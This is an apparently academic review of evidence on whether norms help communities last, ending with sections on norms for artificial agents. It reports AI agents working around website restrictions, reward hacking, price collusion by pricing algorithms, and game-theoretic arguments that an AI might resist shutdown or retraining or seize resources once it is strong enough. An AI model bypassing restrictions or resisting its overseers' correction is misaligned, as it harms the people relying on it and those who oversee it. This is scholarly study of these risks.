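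Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used data on 83 nineteenth-century communes to test the idea that demanding requirements keep out free riders. Someone who wants to share the meals without doing the work is unlikely to join if he must first give up alcohol, meat and his savings. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many such requirements as the secular ones. Stricter religious communes lasted longer than less strict ones, but strictness made no difference among the secular communes.

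The result for secular communes counts against any simple claim that stricter norms make communities last. If the requirements worked only by keeping out free riders, they should have worked for socialists too. Perhaps people put up with a demanding rule for longer when they think God requires it. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested another reason: a religious commune promises its main reward in the next life, whereas a secular one that promises a better life now can disappoint its members within a year.

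Earlier researchers nearly all found that religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. In one study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, objected that most of this work compared two factors at a time and ignored other differences between communes. They took the communes listed in a 1995 directory and used later directories, telephone searches and letters to check which still existed in 2000. Among the 454 communes they analysed, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. They also measured joining fees, shared income and shared meals, but the influences on survival they report are a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land.

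This is better evidence about the causes of survival, but it covers only five years and leaves out some of the strictest groups. The directory did not list traditional monasteries or the colonies of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who hold their property in common, and by one estimate another 700 communes refused to be listed. Owning land may also matter partly because of norms, since a commune can keep land in common only if its members accept that it isn't theirs to sell.

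Rubin and colleagues surveyed living communities and used 215 responses, mostly from one representative of each. The number of membership requirements was unrelated to respondents' satisfaction with how their community made decisions. Satisfaction was about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale in communities whose members had an equal say in decisions. So modern communities may do well without Kanter's severe demands, which hardly any of them make. But satisfaction with decision-making is a poor substitute for survival as a measure, and a representative may not know, or may not admit, what the other members think.

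### Pastures, fisheries and canals

The village with the grazing limit has real counterparts. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom discussed Törbel in *Governing the Commons* (1990), along with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines and fisheries in Turkey. Many economists had assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state takes over or someone divides it into private property. Ostrom found communities that had sustained shared resources for centuries without either.

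The successful systems had very different rules, so Ostrom looked for features they shared and proposed eight "design principles". It should be clear who may use the resource and what its boundaries are. The rules should suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect should be able to help change them. Someone answerable to the users should watch for breaches. Penalties should start small and rise for repeated or serious offences, and there should be a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside governments should let users make their own rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, such as a main canal that feeds smaller ones, there should be organisations at each level.

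Ostrom's original sample was small, but others have since applied the principles widely. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies from 1 to 5 on how strongly each supported the principles. The average was 3.73, just below the 4 that meant moderately supportive. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from people who were not reporting on particular communities.

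Cox and colleagues also examined 77 cases in detail. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the community met the principle and managed its resource successfully over the long term, or did neither. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones, and the association between meeting the principle and success was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the eighth.

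These results are impressive for such a varied set of places, but they depend on what earlier researchers chose to study and record. Most of the case reports did not mention every principle. A researcher who already knows that a fishery has collapsed may look harder for missing rules than one visiting a healthy fishery. Cox and colleagues guarded against their own bias by following each author's judgment over theirs, but this preserves any bias the author had. They also drew partly on a special library at Ostrom's research centre, though it was meant to represent writing on the commons as a whole.

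"Success" here means that the community managed its resource well, which is not quite the same as the community lasting. Some communities appear twice in the data because they managed their resource well for a long time and then struggled when something changed, such as when a timber market opened.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports an experiment with 84 participants in seven populations of twelve. At the start of each of thirty rounds, every player chose to join a group that could impose sanctions or one that could not. Players then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. In a group of twelve, a player got back only about 0.13 of a token for each one contributed, although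 everyone did better if everyone contributed.

All players then received another 20 tokens. Those in the group with sanctions could spend these to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

At first, only 37% chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others because they spent so much punishing each other. By the last round, 93% chose it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51.4, when the most they could all have earned was 52. The original paper describes the other group as "fully depopulated", though 7% of players still chose it in the last round.

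Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table gives the results for the last round. In each pair, the first figure is for groups with sanctions.

| | Chose sanctions | Tokens contributed | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
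| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

In five of the cities, the result met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance, and fewer people moved in Oxford. This is strong evidence that sanctions can attract people and keep them cooperating, at least among Europeans who volunteer for experiments. But punishing someone would be less attractive if each token spent took away only one, and Lo Iacono and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how expensive it can become before the advantage disappears. The sanctioning groups also had time to recover from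 a bad start, while a real community that lost money in its first seasons might not last long enough to benefit.

These experiments test sanctions more directly than norms. The players without sanctions presumably also thought that people should contribute, and some of them did contribute. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, came closer to separating the two by letting some groups first try to agree on how much members ought to contribute. Groups whose members could agree on a standard and punish each other cooperated well with little need for punishment. When players could choose their group, they rejected groups that had punishment but no chance to agree on a standard, and moved either to a group that had both or to one with an elected judge. Punishment therefore seems to work much better when people agree on what it is for.

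### Five thousand Minecraft servers

Online communities let researchers compare thousands of small societies that started under similar conditions, which archives rarely allow. In the video game Minecraft, for example, players build things in a shared world, and anyone can run a server for others to join. Each server starts with almost no rules. Players can steal from each other, wreck each other's buildings and slow the game down for everyone. The person who runs the server can install small programs to deal with these problems, such as ones that ban vandals or lock players' chests.

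Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, monitored servers for two years and analysed 5,216 of them. They measured success by how many players came back at least once a week for a month. Only 35% of servers attracted any regular players besides the person in charge, and fewer than 5% had more than four. Servers with more rules did better only if they were designed for larger numbers of players. This fits the idea that a crowd of strangers needs formal rules even though two or three friends can manage without them.

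However, success may lead servers to add rules. When a server has many regulars, there is more to steal and there are more people to annoy, so its owner has more reason to install protections. Frey and Sumner prefer to see the rules as a condition of success, because a server that can't control vandalism or overloading will lose its regulars. But they accept that success could lead to the rules instead, or that a charismatic leader could explain both.

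Many of these "rules" are also not norms. A program that locks a chest is a built-in constraint, like Latour's door-closer, and works whether or not anyone thinks stealing is wrong. The study didn't measure what players said to each other about stealing. It is therefore evidence that larger communities benefit from some form of regulation, but it doesn't show how much of that regulation has to come from norms.

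### Two shipwrecks

In January 1864, the schooner *Grafton* was wrecked at the southern end of Auckland Island, a cold, uninhabited island south of New Zealand. In May, the *Invercauld* was wrecked near the island's other end, and 19 of the 25 people on board got ashore. Neither party knew about the other. All five men from the *Grafton* survived. After about eighteen months, three of them sailed a rebuilt dinghy to New Zealand, and their captain went back for the other two. Only three of the *Invercauld*'s men were still alive when a passing ship found them after a year.

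The *Grafton*'s men gave themselves rules. They elected the captain, Thomas Musgrave, as "head of the family", agreed that they could vote him out, and wrote down his duties, which included keeping order and settling disputes. They shared the cooking and taught each other languages and mathematics in evening classes. The officers of the *Invercauld* kept their rank but did little to organise the others. The party broke up, and its members left weaker men behind to die. The sociologist Nicholas Christakis uses the contrast in *Blueprint* (2019) to illustrate how much cooperation matters to survival.

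The *Grafton*'s crew was also luckier, so the comparison falls short of an experiment. The *Grafton* lay close to shore in a harbour with plenty of seals, and her crew could salvage tools, canvas, a gun and some food. The *Invercauld* broke up under cliffs at the start of winter and left its men with almost nothing. The *Grafton*'s five men were also easier to feed and organise than the *Invercauld*'s nineteen. The *Invercauld*'s men did have norms, including deference to officers, which may have made things worse. The comparison supports the modest claim that agreed rules helped the *Grafton*'s men use their advantages. They might have survived without those rules, but they would have been less likely to build a boat if they had kept quarrelling over food.

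### The Ik after Turnbull

Turnbull lived with the Ik in the mid-1960s, when they were starving, and described people who took food from the mouths of their own parents. He thought their society was finished and suggested that the Ugandan government scatter them in small groups to end their way of life.

Later researchers described the Ik very differently. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with them in the early 1980s, argued in 1985 that Turnbull knew their language poorly and that some of his informants were not Ik. In 2020 the anthropologist Cathryn Townsend and her colleagues reported on an experiment in which Ik participants could share money with an anonymous person. The participants gave about as much as people in other societies. The Ik also have a saying that it is good to share, and they believe in earth spirits who punish those who don't.

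It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the end of the famine and how much to Turnbull's mistakes. If he was broadly right about what he saw, the Ik survived several years in which hardly anyone followed the rules of sharing, though many of them died. A community can apparently survive a period of widespread rule-breaking if people still have the rules to return to. If Turnbull was wrong, the Ik are not evidence of what happens when norms break down. Either way, they are not an example of a society that lost its norms and collapsed.

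### Rulers who abandoned their obligations

Richard Blanton and three colleagues studied much larger communities in "Moral Collapse and State Failure" (2020). They used data on thirty premodern states and examined four closely: the Roman Empire at its height, Ming China, the Mughal Empire and the Republic of Venice. These four governed well by the standards of their time, providing public services, taxing fairly and putting some limits on rulers' power. They argue that each state began to fail when its leaders stopped honouring obligations that earlier leaders had accepted. People then lost confidence in the government and stopped meeting their own obligations. The well-governed states lasted slightly longer than the more despotic ones but collapsed more severely, perhaps because their people had come to depend on services that disappeared.

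In Rome, the emperor Commodus, who ruled from 180 to 192, neglected the government and performed as a gladiator. But historians who already know that a state failed can easily find a bad ruler shortly before the disaster. Rome had also had bad rulers before Commodus, including Nero, and the western empire lasted almost three hundred years after Commodus. Four cases chosen because they failed can't show how often a state recovers from rulers like these. Perhaps more importantly, the study also suggests that despotic states, whose rulers never accepted such obligations, lasted almost as long. Those states may have relied on norms among their officials and soldiers, as the landlord's loyal guards did, but they evidently lasted without much of a moral bargain between rulers and the ruled.

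### Norms that harm the people who keep them

The Shakers forbade sex and childbearing, so they had to replace every member who died or left with a convert or an adopted child. At their height in the mid-nineteenth century, they had about 4,000 members. If members stayed for thirty years on average, the Shakers needed more than 130 recruits a year to keep their numbers up. They managed this while religious revivals were common and Shaker villages took in orphans. Later, recruits became scarce, and by the 2020s two or three Shakers remained, in one village in Maine.

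Kanter counted celibacy among the practices that strengthened commitment, and she may have been right. Couples and families can draw people's loyalty away from a group, and few organisations founded in the 1770s have lasted as long as the Shakers. Celibacy helped hold them together from day to day, but it also meant they depended on outsiders joining, and they couldn't control how many did.

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many examples of damaging customs in *Sick Societies* (1992) to argue against colleagues who assumed that any long-standing custom must be useful to the people who follow it. The Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, for example, believed that semen increased fertility, so at a wedding many of the husband's male relatives had sex with the bride. This seems to have caused infections that left many women infertile. The Marind-anim kept up their numbers partly by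 capturing children from their neighbours.

Edgerton also discussed the Tasmanians, who stopped eating fish several thousand years before Europeans arrived, although fish were plentiful. Some archaeologists doubt that this was a mistake, because seals and shellfish may have provided more food for the effort. Even if Edgerton was right, the Tasmanians lived in isolation for about ten thousand years, until British colonists killed or removed most of them, so a community with a wasteful norm can still last a very long time. The Marind-anim also lasted, at their neighbours' expense. These cases show that norms can do serious harm, but they are weaker evidence that harmful norms often end communities, though communities that ended this way long ago may have left no one to describe them.

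In "Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms" (2017), Klaus Abbink and three colleagues changed the usual laboratory common-fund game so that each contribution made both the contributor and the group as a whole worse off. When players could punish each other, they did so for failing to contribute. They also contributed more than when they couldn't punish, and ended up poorer. In a second experiment, most participants said that giving nothing was socially inappropriate. They had apparently applied a norm about contributing that makes sense in ordinary life to a game where it did only harm.

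The players in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment could have left a group like this one, and many Shakers did leave theirs, but the Marind-anim brides had nowhere else to go.

### Survivors, causes and necessity

Most of this evidence comes from communities that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. Frey and Sumner began with 370,000 servers and dropped about 70,000 because they did not survive a month. Nobody knows what rules those servers had. The study understates how much rules help if most of them had none, and overstates it if many drove players away with petty restrictions. Historians of communes have the same difficulty with groups that broke up after one bad winter and left no records.

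Causation can also run backwards, because danger can make people cooperate. The Valencia students studied by Eckel and colleagues gave far more when their group might be excluded from the next part of the game. Over the following ten rounds, the surviving groups still contributed 62% of their money on average, compared with 25% in ordinary groups. The experimenters had assigned people to groups at random, and the threat had produced most of the cooperation, but someone who saw only these later rounds might conclude that the groups had survived because their members were unusually cooperative. Similarly, a fishing village may adopt strict limits because its fish are disappearing, so that strict rules are associated with failure even if they help. Or a prosperous village may be able to afford guards and meetings that a poor one can't, and observers will then credit its rules for its wealth.

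The evidence reasonably supports the claim that certain norms help communities survive under certain conditions. The best evidence concerns groups whose members share something they can easily ruin, and who can see and respond to what others do. The experiments rule out reverse causation, and the field studies show similar patterns where people's livelihoods are at stake. The advantage is smaller or absent in secular communes and on small servers.

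There is much less evidence for conditional necessity. No study describes a human community that lasted for generations without norms, but people may make norms wherever they live together, whether they need them or not. To test whether the norms are needed, researchers would have to study communities that faced the usual temptations without any norms, but they can't stop people from bringing norms with them, as the nineteen men from the *Invercauld* did when they arrived with a captain.

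The evidence is also mostly about organisations and resources. When a commune failed, its members usually went to live somewhere else, and when players in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment abandoned a group, they joined the other group. But they needed somewhere to go, and the communities they joined had their own norms.

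## Whether the reasons for norms apply to artificial agents

The arguments for norms depend on facts about human beings, for instance that people can hurt one another and need to sleep. Some of these facts are not true of artificial agents, which also have features that no human has. Researchers disagree about whether the arguments apply to these agents.

### Three views

Some think that independent agents with different goals, whether people or programs, need norms whenever they share a space. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) discusses a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One person would struggle to write all the programs, and would have to revise them whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots negotiated each time their paths crossed, they might spend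 most of the day negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed "social laws", such as keeping to the right of the path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation. Moses and Tennenholtz argue in *Artificial social systems* that practically every system with many agents contains such restrictions.

Keeping right is a convention. A robot that can only keep right isn't following a norm, although its programmer may be. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointed out that the social-law approach assumes agents will obey, which is risky when rival designers build them. He calls a law stable if no agent can guarantee itself more by breaking it while the other obeys. Keeping right is stable because a robot on the left will run into the others. But suppose Ada and Ben send robots to manage their cows, under a law that both must limit grazing.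 If Ben's robot obeys, Ada's still does better by overgrazing, so the law is unstable. Tennenholtz showed that in some encounters no stable law gives both agents an acceptable result.

Others who hold this view want machines to have more than traffic rules. In *The Challenge of Artificial Socio-Cognitive Systems*, Noriega, Padget and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thought designers had to "reproduce features of the human social mind", including commitments, trust and norms. They are concerned with online spaces where people and programs come and go, hide their reasoning, serve different interests and are sometimes incompetent. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) describe rules abstractly enough to cover both people and machines, so that "a goalkeeper must defend its goal" can apply to a child in a meadow or to a robot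 from any manufacturer.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare an AI's instructions to a contract that can't cover everything. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes quickly may knock over a vase in its way. A human worker would walk around the vase, because the job comes with unwritten norms. Durkheim made the same point about contracts between people. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue that developers should align an AI with norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than simply with someone's preferences. The incompleteness of instructions is a separate reason for norms from the herders' dilemma, since even a robot that would never cheat would need a norm against knocking over the vase.

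The opposite view is that machines don't need norms because designers can control what they do or what they want. Tomic and colleagues note that some early software for organising groups of agents did not allow them to break rules. Such control can be inefficient. In one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's schemes, robots that can't sense each other all follow one winding route through every square of a grid. They never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it. Robots that can detect their neighbours can safely use looser rules and much shorter routes.

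Giving every agent the same goal removes conflicts of interest, but two robots cleaning the same building can still block each other in a doorway. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, stress that good behaviour by each part of a system doesn't guarantee good behaviour by the whole. For example, if ten thousand household batteries are all programmed to charge when electricity is cheapest, they may all start at two in the morning and overload the grid. An engineer who controls all the batteries can fix this by staggering the start times, so the batteries don't need norms. Warehouse robots that all belong to one company may likewise work together without norms, as bees in a hive do.

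A third view is that machines need norms only under certain conditions. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) lists conditions under which rules that agents can break are useful. The agents make their own decisions, which the system can't control, and serve different people whose goals may conflict. They may be malicious or incompetent, and can enter and leave as they like. They meet repeatedly and can see what others do. This view is the most defensible, because a warehouse and an open marketplace may both use many artificial agents but differ on nearly all of these conditions.

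### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Computer scientists call it "regimentation" when a system makes breaking a rule impossible, and "regulation" when agents can break the rule but have reason not to. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can prevent an account from going below zero but can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has.

Suppose software agents book restaurant tables for their users. To stop two parties from turning up for the same table, the restaurant's database rejects the second booking. This is a built-in constraint, and nobody would want to replace it with a fine. The restaurant also doesn't want people to book tables they won't use, but the database can't prevent this because it can't predict who will turn up. So the restaurant charges 10 for an unused table. If keeping a spare table is worth 4 to a diner who hasn't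 decided where to eat, the charge will deter her agent if the chance of having to pay is above 40%.

A town's restaurants might try to prevent the problem by limiting each person to one booking per evening. But a woman may want one table for herself and another across town for her parents, and the software will reject the second booking even though nobody would object to it. A manager could make an exception for her, but the software can make only the exceptions that someone thought of in advance.

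The constraint also has to cover every booking service. If different companies run the services, an agent can make one booking through each, and a service that ignores the limit may attract customers from those that enforce it. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, give the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. Bariach and Law think well-behaved AI agents could lose out in the same way to agents from other makers, unless their shared environment gives them reasons for restraint.

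Finally, an agent may get around the constraint, for instance by opening a second account in the name of the diner's husband. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, point out that norms also affect how agents plan. A cyclist who means to obey the traffic rules leaves home earlier. Similarly, an agent that accepted the rule against spare bookings might ask the diner to make up her mind sooner, while an agent that was merely refused a spare booking might try another website. But a constraint works even on agents that don't care about rules or fines, as long as they can't get round it.

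### Which of Hart's facts hold for machines

Hart derived rules about violence, property and promises from five facts about people, and thought the rules were necessary only as long as those facts held. The facts may not hold for agents that can copy themselves, act much faster than people and perhaps become much stronger.

The first fact is vulnerability. Deleting one copy of a program does little harm if another copy is running elsewhere, so such agents have much less need for a rule against killing. But others can still cut off an agent's electricity, lock it out of its accounts or retrain it to pursue a different goal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that no system can achieve its goal once someone has shut it down or erased the goal. This strengthens the case for rules against sabotage and tampering. People are still as easy to hurt, so they still need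 machines to follow a rule against violence.

Designers would most like to change limited altruism, by building something like Hart's angels, but their methods don't reliably produce the goals they intend. Salib and Goldstein describe a program that was supposed to learn to win a boat race in a video game. It got points for hitting objects along the course, and learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same ones repeatedly. Even a perfectly obedient agent may be devoted only to its own user. If Ada's agent and Ben's agent each do all they can for their users, they resemble Hume's father who steals grain for his children. So there is still reason for rules that require restraint wherever agents serve different people.

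Resources are limited for machines too. Agents need chips and electricity, and while one agent is using a chip, others can't. So rules about computing power have much the same basis as rules about fields. Scarcity gives less support to property in data, because copying a file leaves the owner's copy in place. Promises may also matter less in some exchanges, because two programs can swap data in thousands of tiny steps within a second, while Hart's smith had to wait for the harvest.

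Machines might have more self-control than people, since a program need not get tired or bored. But they still misunderstand things. Salib and Goldstein mention a program that learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters. Speed and copying make such mistakes more dangerous. An agent might break a rule ten thousand times before anyone notices the first breach, and if its copies share the same flaw, they may all break the rule at once. Punishment afterwards then protects people less, which strengthens the case for preventive rules, such as a limit on how much money an agent can spend in an hour.

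### If machines become much stronger than people

The rules that protect people from machines depend more on rough equality than on any of the other facts. Hart's strong man has to sleep, and he can't rule for long without helpers. An artificial agent can work day and night and, if it has enough hardware, make its own helpers. The landlord at the well needed guards who expected one another to obey, but an agent whose copies share its goal and can coordinate would have no guards who might desert. Salib and Goldstein think it is best to treat such copies as a single decision-maker.

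Salib and Goldstein give an example in which equally strong people and AIs compete for resources. War would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest, so each side can expect an average of 40% from fighting. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 40% to war.

Now suppose the AIs have a 95% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 76% to them and only 4% to people. Both sides would still do better with a split of 85% to the AIs and 15% to people, but these terms are much worse for people. If the AIs were certain to win and could do so without destroying anything, fighting would be worth 100% to them, and self-interest would give them no reason to leave people anything. Even a settlement that both sides prefer may not last, because AIs that are still getting stronger may soon want better terms.

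As one side grows stronger than the other, it first gains the power to demand more. If it becomes able to win without loss to itself, it also loses its selfish reason for restraint. If machines were the stronger side, people would need rules against violence and theft as much as before, but the machines would have no reason to accept them unless they cared about people. On Hume's view, people would then have no claim to justice, like the weak creatures he described. In *Laws and Morals*, Hart notes that because states differ so much in strength, international law had never covered matters they considered vital. He left open how far nuclear weapons would make states more equal if every state had them.

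### Norms among machines and norms with people

Machines can be roughly equal to one another even if they are not equal to people. Copies of the same program running on similar hardware are about as equal as agents can be. If they serve different owners, Hart's reason for accepting rules applies among them.

Such rules need not be good for people. Darius and colleagues examine the risk that agents in an electricity market will collude without agreeing to. For example, sellers' agents might keep prices high, and whenever one cut its price, the others might undercut it for a week. The agents would then have a rule backed by punishment, and households would pay more for electricity because of it. Hart's slave-owners similarly respected rules among themselves that did not protect the people they enslaved.

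Rules between machines and people are easier to justify if each machine represents a person. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues argue that in ordinary commerce the rules apply to the people whom agents represent, much as a business owner is responsible for a government filing that an accountant prepared. If Ada's agent cheats Ben, he can take Ada to court. Ada and Ben are vulnerable and roughly equal, so Hart's argument still applies to them. This reasoning works well for agents that shop or book tables, but it helps much less with an agent that its owner can't control.

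### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose a way to give people and such agents reasons not to attack each other. They argue that current law encourages conflict because it treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, and each side has reason to strike first. In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are a thousand times Ada and Ben's, so peace is worth 3,000 to each side and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000.

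Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be shut down would help little, because people would lose roughly what the AI gained, and the AI would expect them to take the right back later. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then offer an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cancer cure. Ordinary courts could enforce deals of this size, and the gains from many such deals could far exceed what either side could seize in an attack.

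In Salib and Goldstein's model, attacking a peaceful opponent stops being worthwhile once trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as mutual overgrazing was after the herders introduced fines, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to cooperate. They think legal rights can help create this expectation. They accept that informal norms can settle disputes in small, close-knit communities, but think a huge economy of strangers needs formal law.

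The proposal works only if AIs still have something to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at every task. If chips are its scarcest resource, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because any computing power it uses to control repair robots can't go towards finding primes. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people use energy too.

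In an online discussion of the proposal *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage at producing something, and that as machines make most goods cheaper, a larger share of spending may go to work that still needs people. This is possible, but an AI could also design a repair robot that needs very little computing power, and then it would have no reason to hire people for repairs.

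Guive Assadi, who also wants AIs to be able to earn wages and own property, distinguishes his proposal from Salib and Goldstein's in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He says they expect AIs to keep wanting human workers, for example in data centres. One could defend property rights without this assumption by arguing that AIs with property would not want to set a precedent for seizing it. However, AIs might respect one another's property and still take human property.

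Another difficulty is telling one AI from another, a topic covered in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). If an AI borrows money and then makes a thousand copies of itself, a court has to decide which of them owes the debt.

The most serious objection is that an AI could use its rights to get rich, buy more computing power or weapons, and become strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or a general right to privacy. They suggest that AIs should keep their other rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. They also argue that, in their model, AIs strong enough to threaten people but not sure of winning would attack anyway if they had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict.

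This last argument depends heavily on the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose, which make relations between people and AIs a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that these relations could instead be a game in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. In that case, an AI without rights might never have attacked, and giving it rights might help it become strong enough to win. If an AI can already defeat everyone while losing almost nothing, they think giving it rights makes no difference.

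## Whether a machine can be held to a norm

If AIs owned property and had trading partners, as Salib and Goldstein propose, others could take these away. But a fine deters only an agent that minds paying it. Ada's neighbours can hold her to the grazing limit because she cares about her money, or at least about what they think of her. A robot with its own bank account that cared about neither would keep overgrazing even if they fined it every day.

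The American philosopher John Haugeland put this doubt as "Computers don't give a damn." Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) explains that a computer doesn't care where its next hour of electricity comes from or consider that someone may switch it off if it malfunctions. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland said that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse whichever program has the highest priority. He thought that taking responsibility meant deciding who one is, so he called it "absurd, and even vile" to say that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule.

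This is more of a protest than an argument, and it sets a stricter condition than most norms require. Hart's judge, who applies the law for his salary, accepts a rule without deciding who he is. Haugeland's point that machines don't care is more serious, because even that judge cares about his salary.

Benthall and Salge (2026) make a similar point about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. As Anagnou and Salge summarise it, these models have no bodies to feed and no stake in their own continuation. *Position* (2025) notes that a language model also keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next, unless someone puts the record back into its input. If people scold a model in one exchange, it may therefore have no record of it in the next.

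Lawyers face a version of the same problem. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) argues that debates about AI liability have skipped the question of whether anything in an AI could bear liability. One answer is to hold people liable instead. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that the law can attach consequences to what an AI does without treating it as a person, and still keep humans responsible.

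Others doubt that a machine can take part in a norm even if it behaves well. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a view on which people judge a model's outputs by human standards, but the model does not judge anyone in return. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) similarly distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it, which includes explaining oneself and reacting to corrections. An observer can check how a machine reacts to a correction more easily than whether it cares.

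### Acting as if something matters

Anagnou and Salge agree that language models have no needs, but they don't think this settles whether groups of them can have norms. Researchers who look only for human capacities will find norms only where machine psychology overlaps with ours, and there may be little or no overlap. Anagnou and Salge therefore look first for a pattern in a group's behaviour, then ask what produces it.

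On their definition, a pattern of behavior is a norm if the members of a community share it, if they keep it going by how they treat one another, and if similar communities could have settled on a different pattern. The second condition, social maintenance, requires that members can affect one another, that each has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and that they can affect each other's stakes through rewards or punishments.

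There is a test for each condition:

1. **Regularity.** See whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike. If it doesn't, there is nothing to explain.
2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, and see whether the pattern disappears. A pattern that survives can still count if the same community enforced it earlier, since people often keep rules that nobody has enforced since they were children.
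3. **Several possible outcomes.** Start the community many times under similar conditions, and see whether it settles on different patterns.

Real communities can pass the third test without anyone restarting them. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Within each village, almost everyone divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but villages with similar soil and rainfall used different terms.

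Even a thermostat has a stake in this sense, because it acts as if it cares about the temperature, turning the heating off when you hold a cup of hot tea under it. Haugeland would presumably say that this shows how little the definition has to do with caring. That is a good reason not to blame a thermostat, but it doesn't show that a pattern among machines can't last. Whether the pattern lasts depends on whether each machine changes what it does when others respond to it.

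Two examples from markets show what the third test adds. Trading firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms affect one another's profits, so their behaviour is socially maintained, but only one outcome is possible. If all the firms agreed to hold back, the first to break the agreement would take the profits, and the others have no way to punish a firm for being fast. In 2015, Budish and colleagues analysed this race and argued that it would stop if markets processed orders in batches at frequent intervals. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the race is not a norm, because the structure of the market fixes the result.

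Pricing algorithms can pass the same test. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others punished it with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied from run to run. On Anagnou and Salge's account, this makes the pattern a norm, even though the algorithms have no use for money.

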